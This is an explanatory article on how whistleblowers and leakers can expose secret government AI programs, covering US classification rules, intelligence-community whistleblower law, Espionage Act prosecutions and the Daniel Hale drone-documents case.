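# Whistleblowing and leaks as a check on secret AI programs

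## What a secret AI program is and who is meant to check it

A secret AI program is a government effort to build, use or sabotage artificial intelligence whose existence or workings are classified. The term also covers AI work that a company keeps from the public. People inside such a program can reveal it by whistleblowing, leaking, or a mix of the two. The United States also supervises secret work in other ways, including through inspectors general, two committees of Congress, the courts and a privacy board. Part of that system exists because of a leak. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh, relying on government sources, reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Senate opened an inquiry under Senator Frank Church the next month, and in 1976 it created the permanent intelligence committee that still oversees the agencies.

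It is uncertain whether insiders could do as much about an AI program. Most of the evidence comes from older programs that had little or nothing to do with AI, and only some of it applies to AI programs.

### Classification, compartments and need-to-know

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as harmful to national security if disclosed. Executive Order 13526, which governs the system, sets three levels. Officials mark information "confidential" if its release could damage national security, "secret" if the damage could be serious, and "top secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. To see any of it, a person needs both a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning a job that requires that particular information.

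A compartment restricts information further, to people named on a list. The defence department runs many of its compartments as "special access programs", and it does not admit that some of them exist. The defence secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress for a few of these programs, and then only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees are told about those programs.

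Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information in order to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. But only people with access to the information can tell when someone has broken that rule.

A recent fraud shows how much a compartment can hide. David Rush, a former CIA official, admitted to inventing fake classified programs and using them to divert nearly $200 million in government money, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme*. He will forfeit assets including 298 gold bars, 35 watches and about $40 million in cash, according to *Former CIA official with Top Secret clearance admits to $194 million fraud* (Gioino, 2026). The allegation had become public four months earlier in The Spokesman-Review's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold* (2026), a Washington Post story that relied on people familiar with the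 criminal investigation. The case did not involve AI, and a fake program has no staff who might report what it does. It is still relevant to secret AI programs because the government apparently paid a very large sum for work that hardly anyone could examine.

### Whistleblowers and leakers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports what they believe is wrongdoing, through official channels or outside them. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of secret information, usually to the press. Whistleblowing is defined by what the person reports and a leak by who receives it, so the two can overlap. An engineer who takes evidence of illegal surveillance to an inspector general is a whistleblower but not a leaker. If the engineer gives that evidence to a newspaper, the disclosure is both whistleblowing and a leak. An official who passes a secret to a reporter to win a policy fight is a leaker but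 not a whistleblower.

Under US security rules, whether a disclosure is authorized depends only on who receives it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects the official definitions. An "unauthorized disclosure" is any transfer of classified or controlled information to someone not entitled to receive it, and a "leak" is a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media. Neither definition has an exception for a good motive or for evidence of a crime. The law does protect some reports to some recipients, and these are called protected disclosures.

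### Three kinds of program, and who would know

Secret AI programs fall roughly into sabotage of a rival's AI, surveillance or targeting run by AI, and development of AI systems. They differ a good deal in how many people would know about them and how much each person would understand.

Sabotage means secretly damaging another state's or company's AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the places where foreign adversaries might sabotage American systems: training or test data, software libraries, and the computers on which models train and run. An American operation against a rival would presumably aim at the same places. The people who knew about it would be the officials who approved it, their lawyers, a small team of operators and perhaps a contractor who wrote the code. If the president ran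 it as a covert action, in which the United States hides its role, the president would have to notify Congress but could limit the notice to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders in Congress and the heads of the intelligence committees). Engineers at an AI company would be involved only if the agency needed their help, and they might not learn what the help was for. Staff at the target's data centre would see training runs fail and would probably look for an ordinary bug.

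AI-run surveillance or targeting needs many more people: analysts and officers who act on the output, contractors who connect the databases, lawyers, and company engineers who keep the model running. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that AI systems already identify and rank targets in live operations. They also say that GenAI.mil, the defence department's general AI platform, has over 1.3 million users, though most of them will never work on a secret program. But each person in such a program knows only part of it. An analyst sees a name on a list without knowing how the model chose it, and the engineer who tuned the model may never see the list.

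Secret development, the building of a powerful model out of public view, leaves the largest physical trace because somebody has to buy the chips, put up the building and supply the electricity. Data-centre technicians could tell that a very large training run was under way, though probably not what the model was for. The researchers would know its purpose, as would the managers and officials they answered to. More people would know at a company, where many employees may use an unreleased model in their daily work. Company employees also have a different legal position from government staff.

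### What is public about classified AI work in late 2026

Little beyond the outline of the American effort is public. On 1 May 2026 the defence department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are Impact Level 6, which holds information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, the tier above. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", but Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use the tools, beyond general talk of warfighting, intelligence and office work.

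Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is missing from the list because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). The dispute matters for oversight because a supplier that can refuse certain uses is a modest check on its customer, and government policy is now against suppliers having that power. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also lets agencies develop AI internally where commercial products are inadequate, calls for a plan to commission high-security computing sites, and offers AI companies help with vetting their personnel.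 It promises an annex within 90 days that will cover the most sensitive issues, but the annex will be classified, so the public will not be able to read it.

The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying that rule. The privacy group EPIC dismissed its language on constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A narrower worry is that the people responsible for compliance also run the programs.

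Three days before the memorandum, the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, under nondisclosure and insider-risk rules. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars its use as a licensing system. Still, some of the most important facts about a commercial model, namely what it can attack and how well, may now exist mainly in classified form.

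The House and Senate intelligence committees have both approved bills for fiscal 2027 with substantial AI provisions. The House bill (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) would spend significantly more on frontier models for spying and cyber operations and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. The Senate bill covers oversight in more detail. It would require the director of national intelligence to review how the agencies use AI in lethal targeting, and would require labels on AI output used in targeting decisions. Its most useful provision would require the director to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before an agency deploys it.

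That last provision is awkward because Congress would be relying on one of the government's chief promoters of AI to say which uses were novel. The director, Jay Clayton, also leads the administration's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

An important AI result can stay secret without anyone acting improperly. For example, on 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had first reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say there is no immediate threat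 to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards do not share the flaws.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the public had spent the preceding week guessing, as seemingly mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. On 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. It also joined a separate statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and Bitcoin plunged.

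Security researchers routinely keep such a finding quiet while people repair their systems, and for good reasons. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could in principle use a flaw that nobody else knows about. Nothing suggests that it used this one, but without the dates, an outsider cannot work out how long the government knew before it warned anybody. Only a limited number of officials and company researchers could answer that.

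### The ordinary checks, and how each one learns of a program

Inspectors general sit inside the agencies and investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking. They can demand documents and question staff, but something has to prompt an investigation, typically a complaint or an audit. The CIA director can halt an inspector general's investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days.

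On paper, the intelligence committees have the most power to check secret AI programs. The law obliges the president to keep them "fully and currently informed", and they authorise the agencies' budgets. In practice, they depend on what the agencies tell them. In its 2026 report, the Senate committee complains of "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs "that impede oversight". The complaint concerns space programs, but classified AI work is split between the military and intelligence agencies in the same way. In response to the Rush case, the House committee put a clause in its bill that would forbid the agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, which suggests that legislators are not confident they already see all the money. The public sees even less. The House committee approved its bill behind closed doors, as Federal News Network's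 *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) noted.

Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and a person who does not know about a program cannot show that it harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue over surveillance they feared, because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. Even a plaintiff with proof may lose, because the state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a case. A special court approves some foreign intelligence surveillance in advance, but it hears mostly from the government and rules on the program as the government describes it.

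The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files, but its remit is counterterrorism, which would not normally include a secret training run or the sabotage of a foreign laboratory. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

The remaining checks are the press and the public. Reporters who cover these programs depend on sources. Anyone may request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the requester has to describe the records, and the agency searches its own files. The agency can withhold whatever is properly classified, and it can also refuse to confirm or deny that the records exist.

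All of these checks start to work only after someone with access discloses information. Usually the agency itself does so, because a law requires a report or because its leaders want money or legal cover. If the leaders stay silent or give a misleading account, the information can come only from someone below them. This is the argument for calling insiders the last channel, and it has some merit, particularly for abuses the leaders themselves ordered.

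Outsiders sometimes find secret programs without an insider's help. Satellite photographs show data centres, and security researchers come across malicious code on infected machines. This evidence can establish that a program exists, but it seldom shows who authorised it or whether it was legal. A bigger problem is that compartments restrict insiders as well as overseers. If the analyst sees only the list and the engineer sees only the model, there may be nobody below the leadership who knows enough to recognise an abuse. Anyone who does recognise one still needs a safe place to report it. On 20 May 2026 the Senate committee rejected, by 9 votes to 8, an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden on whistleblower authorities. Its bill kept a smaller measure, which would give inspectors general seven days to provide security guidance to an employee who intends to contact the committees.

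## How US law lets an intelligence employee report wrongdoing

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees who report wrongdoing, but Congress excluded intelligence employees from it. They depend on a patchwork of later laws and one presidential directive. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the history of these measures. Congress first created a way for intelligence employees to report wrongdoing, but those who used it went unprotected for many years.

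### How the law grew

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave employees and contractors a way to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" without breaking secrecy rules. They take the complaint to their agency's inspector general, who sends it to the agency head, who sends it to the intelligence committees. Despite its name, the act does not ban reprisal against them, even though Congress acknowledged at the time that fear of reprisal might be keeping information from the committees.

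The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, which now has 18 organisations. It banned reprisals against employees who complained to that office, unless they knew the complaint was false or did not care whether it was true. It gave little detail on how to enforce the ban.

In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred agencies from firing or demoting intelligence employees, or taking away their security clearances, for reporting wrongdoing to a supervisor, an inspector general or the director of national intelligence. Aftergood (2012), in *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, attributed the directive to Congress's continuing failure to give intelligence staff the protections other employees had. An employee who lost an appeal inside the agency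 could ask for an outside review by a panel of three inspectors general. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, called the directive a significant breakthrough but wanted permanent rights in statute, enforced by someone outside the agencies.

Congress met the first half of that request in Title VI of the intelligence authorisation act for fiscal 2014, which turned the directive's main protections into statute. It also allowed employees to report to the intelligence committees and their individual members. Someone who loses a clearance in reprisal can appeal within the agency and, where practicable, keep a government job in the meantime, but still cannot sue.

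Neither the directive nor the 2014 act protected the jobs of contractors' staff. Edward Snowden, who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, cited this gap after going to the press in 2013. In January 2018, Congress extended the ban on reprisals to contractors' staff, in a law that also renewed foreign surveillance powers. This protection probably matters more to secret AI programs than any of the others, because so much of the expertise is in companies.

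A separate law lets members of the armed forces contact any member of Congress or an inspector general, but it sets out no procedure for sharing classified information with them. An officer in a military targeting unit who wanted to report a faulty AI system would have to work out with an inspector general or a lawyer how to report any classified details.

The most recent substantial changes followed a 2019 complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The Justice Department disputed the inspector general's view that the matter was an urgent concern. The act for fiscal 2022 gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide that question. It also wrote the external review panels and a ban on threatening reprisal into statute. Under the act for fiscal 2023, an urgent concern no longer has to involve classified information, and a complaint to the community-wide inspector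 general no longer has to concern something under the intelligence director's authority.

### Urgent concern and its clock

An urgent concern is any of the following:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency, or violation of law or executive order in the funding, administration or operations of an intelligence activity, as long as it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy
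- a false statement to Congress, or a wilful withholding from Congress, about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity's funding, administration or operation
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, for reporting an urgent concern.

The ban on reprisal may also protect an employee whose report does not qualify as an urgent concern. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information is evidence of lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety.

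The inspector general has 14 calendar days from receiving a complaint to decide whether it is credible and, if it is, to send it to the agency head with the supporting material. The agency head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, and may attach comments. An agency head who sees a personal conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it through the director of national intelligence instead. At the four defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA, such complaints go through the defence secretary.

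If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, does not forward it, or forwards it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. But the employee must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and then follow the agency head's directions on protecting classified material. This gives the agency head considerable control over a complaint that may be about the agency head, particularly because current law sets no firm deadline for giving those directions.

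### An invented example

Suppose an engineer works for a contractor that maintains a classified AI tool at an intelligence agency. The tool is supposed to search intercepted foreign messages. The engineer finds logs of thousands of searches on Americans' names, made without the approvals the law requires, and a manager tells the engineer to drop the subject.

On Monday 1 March 2027 the engineer files a complaint with the intelligence community's inspector general. The engineer must use a classified system, because the logs are secret and sending even a summary of them from a home computer could be a crime. The engineer may also tell a member or staffer of either intelligence committee that the complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what is in it.

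The inspector general has until 15 March to decide. Unlawful searches of Americans' messages should easily qualify as an urgent concern. If the inspector general agrees and forwards the complaint that day, the director of national intelligence has until 22 March, three weeks after the engineer complained, to send it to the congressional committees.

But suppose the agency's lawyers argue that an AI model scanning messages automatically is not legally a "search", and the inspector general accepts this and rejects the complaint on 15 March. The inspector general must tell the engineer by 18 March. On 19 March the engineer gives notice of plans to contact the committees, then waits for the director's office to say which staff may receive the material and in which secure room. A bill now before Congress would require an answer by 26 March, but without it the engineer could wait much longer.

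On 12 April, the agency suspends the engineer's access to classified information. The contractor has no unclassified work to offer and dismisses the engineer. Both actions are illegal if they are reprisals. The engineer has 90 days, until 11 July, to appeal the loss of access, but the agency can win by showing that it would more likely than not have suspended it anyway, perhaps because the engineer copied logs without permission. If the appeal fails, the community-wide inspector general can convene an external panel but does not have to. A panel convened on 1 October would have 180 days, until late March 2028.

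Even when the law works as intended, it passes on information much faster than it helps the person who provided it. The engineer might wait nearly a year for anyone outside the agency to rule, and the ruling would only be a recommendation.

### Where the protection stops

None of these laws protects someone who gives classified information to the press. The engineer in the example would lose all protection and could face prosecution for handing the logs to a newspaper, even if the logs proved a crime.

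The director of national intelligence can also stop the community-wide inspector general's investigations, on the same terms as the CIA director can stop those of the CIA's inspector general. The inspector general may send the intelligence committees comments on the director's explanation. The power seems to cover investigations but not the forwarding of complaints, so it would be an awkward way to hide a program from Congress. It could still stop anyone from establishing the facts, which may take months of technical work for a complicated AI system.

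Courts offer almost no help. The 1998 act rules out judicial review of how officials handle a complaint, and the 2014 act rules it out for decisions about clearances. Courts had largely withdrawn from clearance disputes long before the 2014 act. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Trident submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to refuse the clearance. The Court thought such judgements belonged to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provided otherwise.

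The Egan ruling matters to whistleblowers, although Egan was not one, because an agency can end an intelligence employee's career by revoking their security clearance. The agency has to give a reason, but courts will rarely examine whether it was the real one.

The employee is left with the agency's own process, in which the agency head makes the final decision. Under Directive 19, the head must "carefully consider" an inspector general's findings and recommendations but may refuse to act on them. The same rule applies when an external panel sides with the employee.

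In 2016 an external panel concluded that George Ellard, a former inspector general of the NSA, had retaliated against an NSA employee who had reported wrongdoing. NSA whistleblowers were supposed to take their complaints to Ellard's office, and he had said publicly in 2014 that Snowden could have done so. The NSA's director, Michael Rogers, accepted the panel's finding and moved to dismiss Ellard. Ellard appealed to the defence department, which reportedly overturned the dismissal, and he stayed in government.

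The panel deserves credit for ruling against such a senior official, and the agency head did act on the ruling. But the panel could not enforce its finding once another part of the executive branch disagreed. An employee deciding whether to report a secret AI program would have reason to take that into account.

### Lawful but dangerous programs

A secret AI program could be dangerous without breaking any law. For instance, the president can lawfully approve the sabotage of a foreign laboratory's AI, and the code might spread further than anybody intended. AI company employees have already faced a similar problem. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that laws protecting reports of lawbreaking were little use to employees who feared risks that were not yet illegal.

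The intelligence laws are better in this respect, at least as written. A "serious or flagrant problem" does not have to be illegal, and neither does a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety". An engineer who found that a targeting model often mistook ambulances for military trucks would have a good case under both phrases. So would one who found that sabotage code could disable hospital computers.

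It is much less clear that the law would help an employee who thinks the whole program is a mistake. A researcher might believe, for example, that an agency is secretly training a system it will not be able to control. Officials could call this a difference of opinion about public policy, which the definition of urgent concern excludes. The danger would also have to be "specific", and experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and when it might happen.

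Case law on ordinary federal employees gives a rough idea of how an inspector general might approach the question. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. By that standard, the researcher would have a stronger case with a failed safety test than with a general argument about AI risk, even if the argument concerned a far larger danger.

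Misleading Congress about a material fact is also an urgent concern, whether or not the underlying program is legal. If an agency told the committees that its model had passed a safety test when it had failed, the researcher could report the false statement without having to persuade anyone about the risk. The Senate committee's proposal that agencies report novel uses of AI before deploying them would make this route more useful, because deliberately omitting a use could count as withholding information from Congress.

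### What employees sign

People who join a classified program sign agreements never to disclose what they learn. Congress has long required these agreements to state that they do not override an employee's right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. The current version, in the 2026 appropriations law, bars agencies from spending money to implement or enforce an agreement that lacks this wording.

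The NSA has not followed the rule consistently, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026), published on 18 August. The NSA could not give the inspectors a list of its nondisclosure agreements, so they searched its files and found five. Four did not mention whistleblower protections, and the fifth had incomplete wording. Another five documents implied a duty of secrecy but were not labelled nondisclosure agreements, and they also lacked the required wording.

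Some of this is minor. The four agreements that entirely omitted whistleblower rights included forms for test proctors and for members of an advisory board that was not operating at the time. The two standard government forms that new employees sign do have the right wording.

The forms for access to compartments are a more serious problem. Individual NSA offices write their own briefing sheets from a template, and accepting one electronically counts as signing a nondisclosure agreement. The template lacked the required wording. Two NSA staff opened their own sheets during interviews with the inspectors, and those lacked it too. The inspector general warned that people who accept these sheets may not realise they can still report wrongdoing.

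A defective form does not take away anyone's legal rights, and NSA employees also take annual training on whistleblowing. But someone entering a secret AI program at the NSA would probably see one of these forms just as they were told how sensitive the program was. The inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had already notified the NSA of possible problems, then checked again and found that it had not made the necessary changes. The NSA has now agreed to revise the forms and put somebody in charge of them.

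The review grew out of an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Grassley and other critics in both parties have also criticized a Trump administration proposal for a standard government-wide nondisclosure agreement, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog*. They fear it would discourage employees from reporting misconduct. The administration was still considering the idea in September 2026, when Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if agencies disciplined them for violating such agreements, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*. The proposed agreement may have only a modest effect on secret AI programs, since their staff already sign lifetime agreements. It could have a larger effect on employees in civilian agencies who come across evidence of such a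 program and have never signed anything similar.

### Attempts to change the law in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to fix several of these weaknesses. The bill described in its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have let inspectors general send urgent concerns to Congress without going through agency heads. An agency that revoked a whistleblower's clearance would have needed "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done so even without the whistleblowing, a much stricter test than the present one. The bill would also have removed the cap on damages for people who lost clearances in reprisal, and let whistleblowers sue if someone exposed their identity to punish them.

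Congress appears to have dropped these proposals before the final vote. The intelligence act for fiscal 2026 became law as part of Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and none of its section headings mentions whistleblowers.

The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 is less ambitious, and its main whistleblower provision is the seven-day deadline for security guidance, which would have helped the engineer in the example. Senator Ron Wyden, whose broader amendment failed, welcomed the deadline in views printed with the Senate Intelligence Committee's report because it would stop intelligence chiefs from blocking a complaint by withholding guidance. But he objected that the bill left out protections that earlier committee bills had contained, in some cases for five years. The bill also does nothing for employees who are afraid to let the director see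 the details of their complaint. Federal News Network reported that the House bill would give the community-wide inspector general new powers.

A separate bill on contractors, S. 4631, could do more for people working on AI. The Senate passed it without objection on 21 May 2026 (text reproduced at congress.wiki, 2026). It would bring intelligence contractors under the general laws that protect federal contractors' staff. Those laws let an employee take a reprisal claim to federal court if the agency does not provide a remedy. The bill would also protect a contractor's employee who refuses an order to break a law related to the contract. It would bar officials from asking a company to carry out a reprisal, and bar companies from making employees sign these rights away. An engineer at an AI company would therefore be protected for refusing to run the unlawful searches, as well as for reporting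 them.

It is uncertain whether the final law will cover intelligence contractors. The House passed its own version, which does not cover them, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. However, a summary by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, appears to treat both the House and Senate versions as covering them. The House also scheduled the Senate's bill, with amendments, for 30 November, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026), but postponed action that day after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times's *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

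## Prosecution under the Espionage Act and the case of Daniel Hale

An insider who gives classified information to the press will most likely face charges under the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in 1917, soon after the United States entered the First World War. No single American law forbids every disclosure of classified information. Prosecutors rely mainly on two subsections of section 793 of the federal criminal code to charge leakers. These make it a crime to pass defense secrets to anyone "not entitled to receive" them, whether that person is a foreign agent or a newspaper reporter. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

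### What prosecutors must prove

Subsection (d) applies to people who had lawful access to the material, and subsection (e) to people who did not. An analyst who leaks a report from her own project would fall under (d). If she went looking for reports on somebody else's project, she would normally fall under (e). In either case, prosecutors have to prove that:

- the material related to the national defence
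- the defendant passed it, or tried to pass it, to someone not entitled to receive it, or kept it instead of returning it
- the defendant acted wilfully
- if the case concerns information and not a document or other object, the defendant had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

The Supreme Court read the phrase "relating to the national defence" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941), calling national defence a "generic concept of broad connotations" that includes the armed forces and related preparations. The material does not have to be classified. Lower courts have added two limits, according to *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report. The government must have held the information closely, and its release must be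 at least potentially damaging to the United States or useful to a foreign power.

The jury decides whether the material meets this test, but a classification stamp is strong evidence that it does, and judges rarely second-guess the officials who applied it. In 2013, one judge went further and ruled that prosecutors did not have to show potential damage at all. The defendant in that case, Stephen Kim, was a State Department contractor who told a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear plans.

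"Wilfully" means that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful. Prosecutors do not have to show any wish to harm the country. In 2006 a judge in a case against two lobbyists did require proof of bad faith for leaks of information rather than documents, but Mulligan and Elsea note that later courts declined to follow him. In the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, the judge thought that someone trained in the classification system could largely infer the danger from the fact that the information was classified.

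The law would discourage the hypothetical engineer who found logs of illegal searches. If the engineer gave the logs to a newspaper, prosecutors would not need to prove that the engineer had "reason to believe" the disclosure could cause harm, because logs are documents. If the engineer described them from memory, prosecutors would need to prove this, but the classification markings would provide most of the proof. The engineer could argue that proof of a crime does not damage national security. Prosecutors would answer, probably correctly, that the logs also reveal whose messages the agency can intercept.

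### Why juries do not hear about motive

None of these elements depends on why the defendant leaked, and prosecutors use that to keep the reasons out of court. In September 2019 they asked the judge in the case of Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, to exclude any evidence of good motive. They argued that Hale's views would turn the trial into "an inquest of U.S. military and intelligence procedures", as Aftergood (2019) reported in *A Leaker's Motives Are Irrelevant, Gov't Says*. They also wanted to stop the defence from telling jurors that Hale could go to prison.

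There was a precedent for keeping a leaker's motive out of a trial. Daniel Ellsberg stood trial in 1973 for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. When his lawyer asked him why he had done it, the prosecutor objected that the question was immaterial, and the judge agreed. The judge ended the trial before the jury reached a verdict, after learning of government misconduct, including a break-in at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

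In *Defendant's Consolidated Response* (Kamens, Richman and Mertz, 2019), Hale's lawyers conceded that the offences do not require an intent to harm the United States. They argued that motive could still be relevant indirectly. If Hale had chosen only documents that he thought harmless and important to public debate, the jurors would need to know his purpose to understand the selection, and his judgement about the danger might help them decide whether the documents were potentially damaging.

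Judge Liam O'Grady refused to dismiss the case and granted the government's requests about trial evidence only in part, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *District Court Op., United States v. Hale* (2019). Hale later pleaded guilty, so no jury heard the case. Congress has never enacted a public-interest defence, and Mulligan and Elsea found that no court had ever acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. A leaker can explain their motives to the judge at sentencing, when only the length of the sentence remains to be decided.

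### What the drone documents showed

Among American cases, Hale's is the closest to a leak about an automated targeting program. In 2012 he worked at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, where he helped find targets for drone strikes. The analysts often located people by their mobile phones. After leaving the Air Force he took a job with a defence contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images. There he printed 36 documents, 23 of them unrelated to his work, and gave at least 17 to a reporter, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison for Disclosing Classified Information to Reporter*. The government did not name the news outlet, but its filings strongly implied it was The Intercept, which published the series "The Drone Papers" in October 2015.

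The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reports on Operation Haymaker, a campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in northeastern Afghanistan. Over five months in 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people whom the military recorded as "enemy killed in action". Only 19 strikes got a "jackpot", meaning the person they were aimed at. It is unclear from the slides whether the 155 include those 19, so the share of the dead who were not the intended targets is 88% if they do and 89% if they don't.

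The military's table nevertheless gave the airstrikes a success rate of 70%, apparently by dividing jackpots by missions, a calculation that leaves out everyone else who died. The 27 ground raids in the same period had a rate of only 48%, although they captured 61 people and killed two.

These figures do not show how many of the dead were civilians, because someone other than the target could still have been an enemy fighter. But The Intercept's unnamed source said that the military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise. Hale made the same complaint in a letter to the judge. Under this practice, the military would usually record a mistaken strike as a correct one.

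The target's identity could also be doubtful. In October 2012 officers requested permission to kill a Taliban subcommander named Qari Munib, and rated their confidence between nine and ten on a ten-point scale. A drone then killed a man whom analysts had matched to signals linked to Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the strike or the drone had killed someone else.

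The record-keeping problem in these documents also applies to AI targeting, although people chose these targets and the documents don't show how well AI does the job. If engineers trained or tested a targeting model on records like Haymaker's, the model would look far more accurate than it was, because the records counted most of the people killed by mistake as enemies. An outsider could not discover this from the success rate alone. Hale's documents were slides that a journalist could read and check with a calculator, whereas evidence about a model's errors might be scattered through logs that hardly anyone outside the program could interpret.

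The leaked documents had a modest effect on policy. In 2016 the Obama administration began requiring public reports of civilian deaths from covert strikes, and estimated that between 64 and 116 civilians had died. The Intercept (2021) attributes the change to years of pressure and describes the documents as only part of the background. The Trump administration later revoked the requirement.

### Charges, plea and prison

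The FBI apparently searched Hale's home in August 2014, more than a year before the articles appeared, according to emptywheel's *On the Curious Timing of Daniel Everette Hale's Arrest* (2019). Prosecutors did not charge him until 2019. The five counts covered obtaining, keeping and passing on defence secrets, disclosing communications intelligence, and theft of government property. Together they carried up to 50 years in prison, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

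On 31 March 2021 Hale pleaded guilty to one count of keeping and transmitting defence information, which cut the maximum sentence to ten years. The authorities jailed him before sentencing, and his lawyer declined to say why, according to The Intercept's *Drone Whistleblower Daniel Hale Jailed Ahead of Sentencing* (2021). In a letter to the judge, Hale described depression and post-traumatic stress, as well as a strike that missed a car near Jalalabad carrying two small children, one of whom died of shrapnel wounds.

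The Dissenter's *Daniel Hale Receives 45-Month Sentence For Releasing Drone Documents* reported that prosecutors asked for nine years. On 27 July 2021, Judge O'Grady sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and permanently dismissed the other four counts. He wanted the sentence to deter people Hale might inspire, according to *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in prison*, a page by Hale's supporters at the Courage Foundation.

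The judge also told Hale that he could have been a whistleblower "without leaking any of these documents", in remarks The Washington Times (2021) reprinted. This is only partly true. Hale had already spoken publicly against drone strikes, but the Haymaker figures were classified, so repeating them aloud would also have been a crime. Without them, he had only his word against the president's assurances that strikes were precise. The official channels were also weaker then, because the ban on reprisals did not yet cover contractors' staff.

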